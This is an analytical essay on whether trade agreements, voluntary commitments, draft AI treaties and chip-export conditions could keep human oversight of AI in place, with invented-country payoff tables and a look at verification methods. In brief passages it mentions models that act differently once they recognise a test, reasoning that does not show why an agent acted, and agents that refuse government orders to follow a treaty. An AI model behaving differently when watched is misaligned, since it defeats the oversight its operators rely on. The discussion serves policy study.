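A regulator who wants to verify that people can control an AI system may need to examine its software. Since the 2010s, many trade agreements have restricted demands for this kind of access to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. The USMCA bars Mexico, Canada and the United States from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling the software. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain has a similar clause.

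These clauses have exceptions. The USMCA lets a regulator or court obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case if it protects the code from disclosure. Regulators can so examine a system after something has gone wrong, but it is less clear whether a government could require every developer to submit its code for approval before release. The clauses also don't settle whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code. They don't prevent a country from requiring a stop button, but they could make it harder to check in advance that the button works.

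The United States stopped supporting such clauses in WTO talks in October 2023, partly because it wanted more freedom to regulate its own technology companies. Since 2025 it has used tariffs to press other countries to regulate those companies less.

- In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.
- That August the EU agreed in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", while insisting that its digital laws were not open to negotiation.
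- In October Malaysia signed an agreement that included a promise not to make American companies provide source code as a condition of doing business there.
- In November South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

Few of these commitments mention AI, and none forbids human oversight. They probably make governments less willing to adopt strict rules that fall mainly on American companies, since American officials can see almost any such rule as discriminatory. A few days after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. European companies had been asking for a delay since at least that summer, so American pressure does not by itself explain the postponement. But it makes it harder to tighten the Act later. In a country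 that depends on the American market, an external commitment may now help keep the looser rule in place.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies have also promised governments that they will manage the risks of AI themselves. In 2023 seven of them promised the Biden administration that they would test their models and protect them from theft, and others joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

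Nobody can enforce these promises in court, and companies have kept them unevenly. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53% and the best 83%. Companies got no credit for work they did but didn't publish, especially on security, so actual compliance may be better. Google received bad publicity but no penalty after 60 British legislators accused it in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing a model before publishing full details of its safety tests.

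The latest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make these promises easier to check than those of 2023. But no other state is a party to the accord, so a later president could abandon it without breaking an international obligation. Trump similarly revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

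## Whether outside commitments could protect AI safeguards

Few governments outside the EU would break an international obligation by dropping their rules on human oversight of AI. New commitments could change that. But as AI becomes more capable, governments and companies may have less reason to keep people in charge, and the people who would defend a safeguard may lose the means to do so. Rules on tariffs and budget deficits do not face this pressure.

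### Why governments might stop wanting safeguards

States have always needed citizens to pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve as police and soldiers. A government that treats them badly enough loses revenue, or gives orders that nobody carries out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from AI profits, and software could replace many of the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. The paper compares this to countries that live off oil, whose governments need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

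AI safeguards can erode without any AI system rebelling. A company that has people check every decision is slower than a competitor that doesn't. A state that keeps people in its army and administration may fear a rival that has automated both. Companies can also spend their profits from AI on lobbying for looser rules, which bring more profits. In the rule for reversals, G > pS + L + D, the gain from dropping a safeguard (G) then grows over time, while the political damage at home (D) shrinks because strikes and disobedience no longer hurt the government much. A foreign penalty that is large enough to prevent a reversal today could therefore be too small in ten years.

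*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far, but the political part of the argument is more speculative. Retired people do little paid work and seldom strike, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. Citizens no longer needed as workers could keep some influence in the same way as long as elections stayed fair, though Hungary's experience suggests that this shouldn't be taken for granted.

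Kulveit and colleagues include laws on human oversight and limits on AI autonomy among their remedies, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the use that a law forbids, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt such laws, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such safeguards depend on international coordination.

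### Two invented countries

Suppose a small country has a law that no AI system may refuse someone a benefit or put them on a police watch list until an official has reviewed the case. The country buys all its advanced chips abroad, and its suppliers have agreed to stop deliveries if it repeals the law. A new government would gain 10 from repealing the law, through lower costs and a more obedient administration, but would lose 5 a year without the chips.

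A leading AI power has a similar law, which also covers its armed forces. It makes the best AI systems itself and would gain 30 from dropping the law because it expects to pull ahead of its main rival. Its trading partners could impose tariffs that cost it 2 a year, but they depend on its technology and would probably do nothing.

The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, in which a government looks four years ahead and discounts the future at 10% a year.

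| Case | Gain | Expected penalty today | Lost investment and anger at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country repeals the law (penalty 90% likely, from year one) | 10 | 14.3 | 2 | Law stays |
| Small country keeps the law but empties it (30% likely, from year three) | 8 | 2.2 | 0 | Safeguard falls |
| Leading power repeals the law (20% likely, from year two) | 30 | 0.9 | 4 | Law falls |
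| The same, but its rival responds by dropping its own safeguards | 3 | 0.9 | 4 | Law stays |

The threat of cancelled deliveries protects the text of the small country's law much better than it protects how officials apply it. If the country repeals the law, everyone can see it, and its suppliers can cancel the next delivery. If the government instead tells officials to approve whatever the system recommends, foreign inspectors may need two years to find out, and the suppliers may then disagree about whether the oversight was inadequate.

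The leading power can repeal its law openly because nobody is both able and willing to punish it. Only its rival can deter it, by removing the advantage that the leading power hopes to gain from repeal. With these numbers, the leading power keeps its law only if it thinks the rival is at least 93% likely to notice the repeal and respond in kind. Two leading powers that want to bind each other would therefore need to see very clearly what the other is doing.

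### Proposed treaties and how to leave them

Most draft AI treaties limit how companies and states develop the most powerful systems. They don't require officials to review individual decisions, but their rules on inspection and withdrawal could also protect a commitment to human oversight.

One of the strictest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI, if built with anything like current methods, to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and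 monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable.

The coalition would act much faster than the EU does. If one member accused another of a breach, the accused country would have five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. The coalition's executive council could call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

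But the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, whereas a state facing Article 7 proceedings in the EU at least has no vote. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence and verification efforts. Each would be deterred mainly by what the other might do on its own.

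A country could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. During that year, it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under supervision. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

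Scher and colleagues say that these exit terms go further than those they found in past treaties. The Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause makes a departing state keep paying for breaches. This draft would take away the equipment that made leaving worthwhile, so it lowers G as well as raising S. It would work on a country that others could force to comply, but if the United States or China refused to hand over its chips, the only remaining penalty might be a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each power shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

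*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when limits on frontier AI should end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none included conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
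| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | No country has left |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined, and left again in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | No country has left |

The countries that left were major powers, except for North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many states do not recognise its withdrawal.

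Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering catastrophic misuse, damage to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave early with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, and members would need to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

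Four months' notice may suit competition between states, but it offers little protection against a change of government. If a country votes every four years and its government gives notice at a random moment, the chance that an election falls within the notice period is 25% with 12 months' notice and about 8% with four. Hungary stayed in the International Criminal Court because an election fell within its notice period. The five-year term has a similar weakness because extending it requires agreement. A government that wants the limits gone can withhold its consent, much as the United States did when it refused to renew the USMCA.

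A fixed limit also treats all large models alike. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold under strict supervision. An international network of government AI safety institutes would audit the models and the company's security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Almost none of these institutes has the power to do that today.

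It is difficult to prove that a pause is necessary. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's institute, which has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. A government that wanted to avoid a pause could usually dispute the test results, which lowers p.

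### Chips as a continuing reward

The closest parallel to EU accession is a proposal to make access to advanced chips depend on safeguards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls it a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would check whether a country regulated its most powerful AI systems properly, and members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed the check. The proposal follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to international inspections.

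The EU can't take back membership once it has granted it, but suppliers could keep rewarding compliance with chips indefinitely, because chips become outdated within a few years and a country that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying them. A country that restored its safeguards could start buying again. Few countries would have to take part. According to Belfield, many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

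The threat weakens if the country can manage with its old chips. Running an existing model that decides on benefits takes far less computing power than training a new one. If the old chips kept everything running for two years in the invented small country, the expected penalty for repeal would fall from 14.3 to 6.5, and the government would drop the law. Smuggling chips or learning to make them would weaken the threat further. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was limited and that self-sufficiency was years away, but a safeguard meant to last for decades can't rely on either remaining true.

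Belfield also expects resentment, since some countries would decide what others may buy. China might see the agreement as hostile, although he argues that it would at least offer a way out of existing export controls. The suppliers would also choose the conditions. Belfield's conditions concern the training of powerful models, so the suppliers would have to add a rule on officials who decide about benefits. The United States could also use chips, as it has used tariffs, to press other countries to regulate its technology companies less. The agreement would not bind the United States itself, because nobody could cut off its supply in the same way.

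### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could also build a commitment into the AI systems they use. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey their government unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, consider how to interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk exceeded an agreed level, it would refuse and could suggest a lawful alternative.

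One of Kulveit and colleagues' fears is that AI could remove a check on governments. A government that orders something illegal currently depends on people who may refuse, leak the order to a newspaper or worry about going to prison. An obedient AI agent would do none of these things. An agent that followed a treaty on human oversight could replace part of that lost check, for instance by refusing to add someone to a watch list until an official had reviewed the case. It would also act at once, whereas a court might take years.

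Current AI systems may not be reliable enough. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which legal scholars asked AI models about customary international law. The models correctly explained how lawyers identify it and gave plausible answers, but they had not followed that method themselves and had instead relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups, rather than evidence of what states do. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not show why it acted. Models can also behave well when they recognise a test and behave differently afterwards.

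The bigger problem for an external anchor is that the government owns the agent and can retrain it, replace it, or give the forbidden task to another department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. Other countries would need to check which agents the government was using and that nobody had altered them since the last inspection. If the government left the treaty, the agents would presumably stop following it. The design could make small and unauthorised breaches much rarer, but someone outside would still have to deter the leadership from abandoning the safeguard.

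### Real oversight and oversight on paper

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways for states to check on each other's large AI projects. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are intelligence services, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Together, the six methods could let states find out which models a data centre had run, and with what data and code. States could also confirm that a model had passed an agreed test and detect computing power that another state had not declared.

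The technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that most methods need years of work, though inspectors inside data centres could often replace them. They consider it especially hard to monitor every copy of a model already in use, the stage when most human oversight takes place.

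Even perfect versions of these tools would miss much of what matters. An inspector could confirm that a system has a working stop button and waits for a person's approval before it acts, but could not tell from the same records whether that person had read the file. Very rapid approvals would look suspicious, but a government could make its officials wait a few minutes before approving.

Planting mistakes would be a better test. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays. An inspector could slip 50 wrong recommendations into an official's normal work and stop them before they affected anyone. If the official caught 10, the true rate at which they catch mistakes would probably be between 11% and 33%, which few people would call effective oversight.

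This would still leave ways to cheat. Officials who know a test is under way will be more careful than usual. They may spot a mistake but let it pass because their manager punishes anyone who slows things down. The inspector would also need access to confidential files, which governments might allow for decisions about benefits but would be unlikely to allow for military targets. Such tests would be even less useful at the top of government, where a minister may sign every decision personally while relying on AI for the facts, the options and the wording. An error rate can't show whether the minister or the AI is really deciding.

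Officials often know whether their review is a formality. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty forbids retaliation against people who report violations and offers them and their families asylum. A treaty on human oversight could give the same protections to a benefits officer or a soldier. Their reports would probably reveal more about whether oversight is real than any device attached to a chip, as long as enough people still worked in these jobs to notice.

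### The case for outside enforcement

A government can cut a national regulator's budget or replace its head, and an AI company with enough influence can persuade it to. Neither the government nor the company can easily do this to a court outside the country, such as the EU's Court of Justice, which got Polish judges reinstated. If companies gained too much influence over one country's AI safeguards, judges and inspectors who don't depend on that country's government might still enforce them.

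Common rules also reduce the fear of falling behind, which is probably a government's best argument for dropping a safeguard. In the invented example, the leading power's gain fell from 30 to 3 once its rival would match whatever it did. Some companies seem to be in a similar position. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. If a company or country would accept a limit provided others did, a treaty gives it something it could not achieve alone.

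These arguments are reasons to act early, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens would have no reason to accept outside judges. Moravcsik argued that governments accept such judges when they fear their successors. If he is right, a government that still depends on its citizens might use them to bind later governments that don't.

### The case against, and some replies

Outside enforcers may face the same temptation as national governments to loosen safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that affect every state and company, and the same few companies can lobby in Brussels, London and Tokyo. The EU postponed its rule on human oversight after European companies asked for a delay. If all the members of a treaty come to prefer looser rules, they can change it.

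Governments need not all be tempted to loosen the rules at the same time, though, and countries with no AI industry have less to gain from doing so. A treaty could also let people enforce it themselves, as investment treaties and the European Convention on Human Rights do. If people could sue over decisions that no human had properly reviewed, some enforcement would continue after governments lost interest. This would still require independent judges and a state that obeyed them.

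The strongest states have no higher authority to hold them to their commitments. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that states cheat when their security is at stake, and that authoritarian states would use a treaty to catch up while the United States complied. They add that monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which countries are very unlikely to grant. They see American leadership as a better guarantee of safety than a treaty.

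Their argument is strong against a treaty that relies on trust, but weaker against one that lets each side see what the other is doing, since the United States would not then have to keep its word alone. However, Baker and colleagues show that the technology for this is unfinished. American leadership also does not stop an American government from dropping its own safeguards. The USMCA gives some support to McBride and Thierer's pessimism, although the United States, which imposed tariffs on its partners, is a democracy.

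Treaties are also slow to take effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature for over two years and is still not in force. A numerical limit written into a treaty can also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that pace, a developer could stay under a limit of 10²⁴ operations and build a model that would have needed 243 times as many when the treaty was signed. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as computing power, which makes it far more intrusive. It also lets a technical body adjust definitions and limits without amending the treaty, unless the executive council vetoes the change.

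An outside commitment would make the rule harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong. If an AI system diagnosed a disease more accurately than doctors, requiring a doctor to confirm every result might delay treatment and add errors. Inspection powers could also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

Regular reviews could help, especially if they made a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for a conference every three years, and its main text can change only if the whole executive council agrees. They value this unanimity requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also lets a single member block stricter rules. A five-member council could instead require three votes to tighten a rule and all five to loosen it. The Paris Agreement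 has a mild version of this idea, since each country's new climate plan is supposed to go further than its last. Its record is discouraging. Finke reports that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

A clause like this would also make overly strict rules hard to correct, because one government could keep a harmful rule in place. The members could let one country suspend the rule as a trial, with published error rates, and allow four votes to loosen it if people were no worse off without it. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as worse off. Governments would probably also demand an easy way to withdraw before they accepted a rule that others could tighten against their will, and a short notice period for withdrawal would undo much of the protection.
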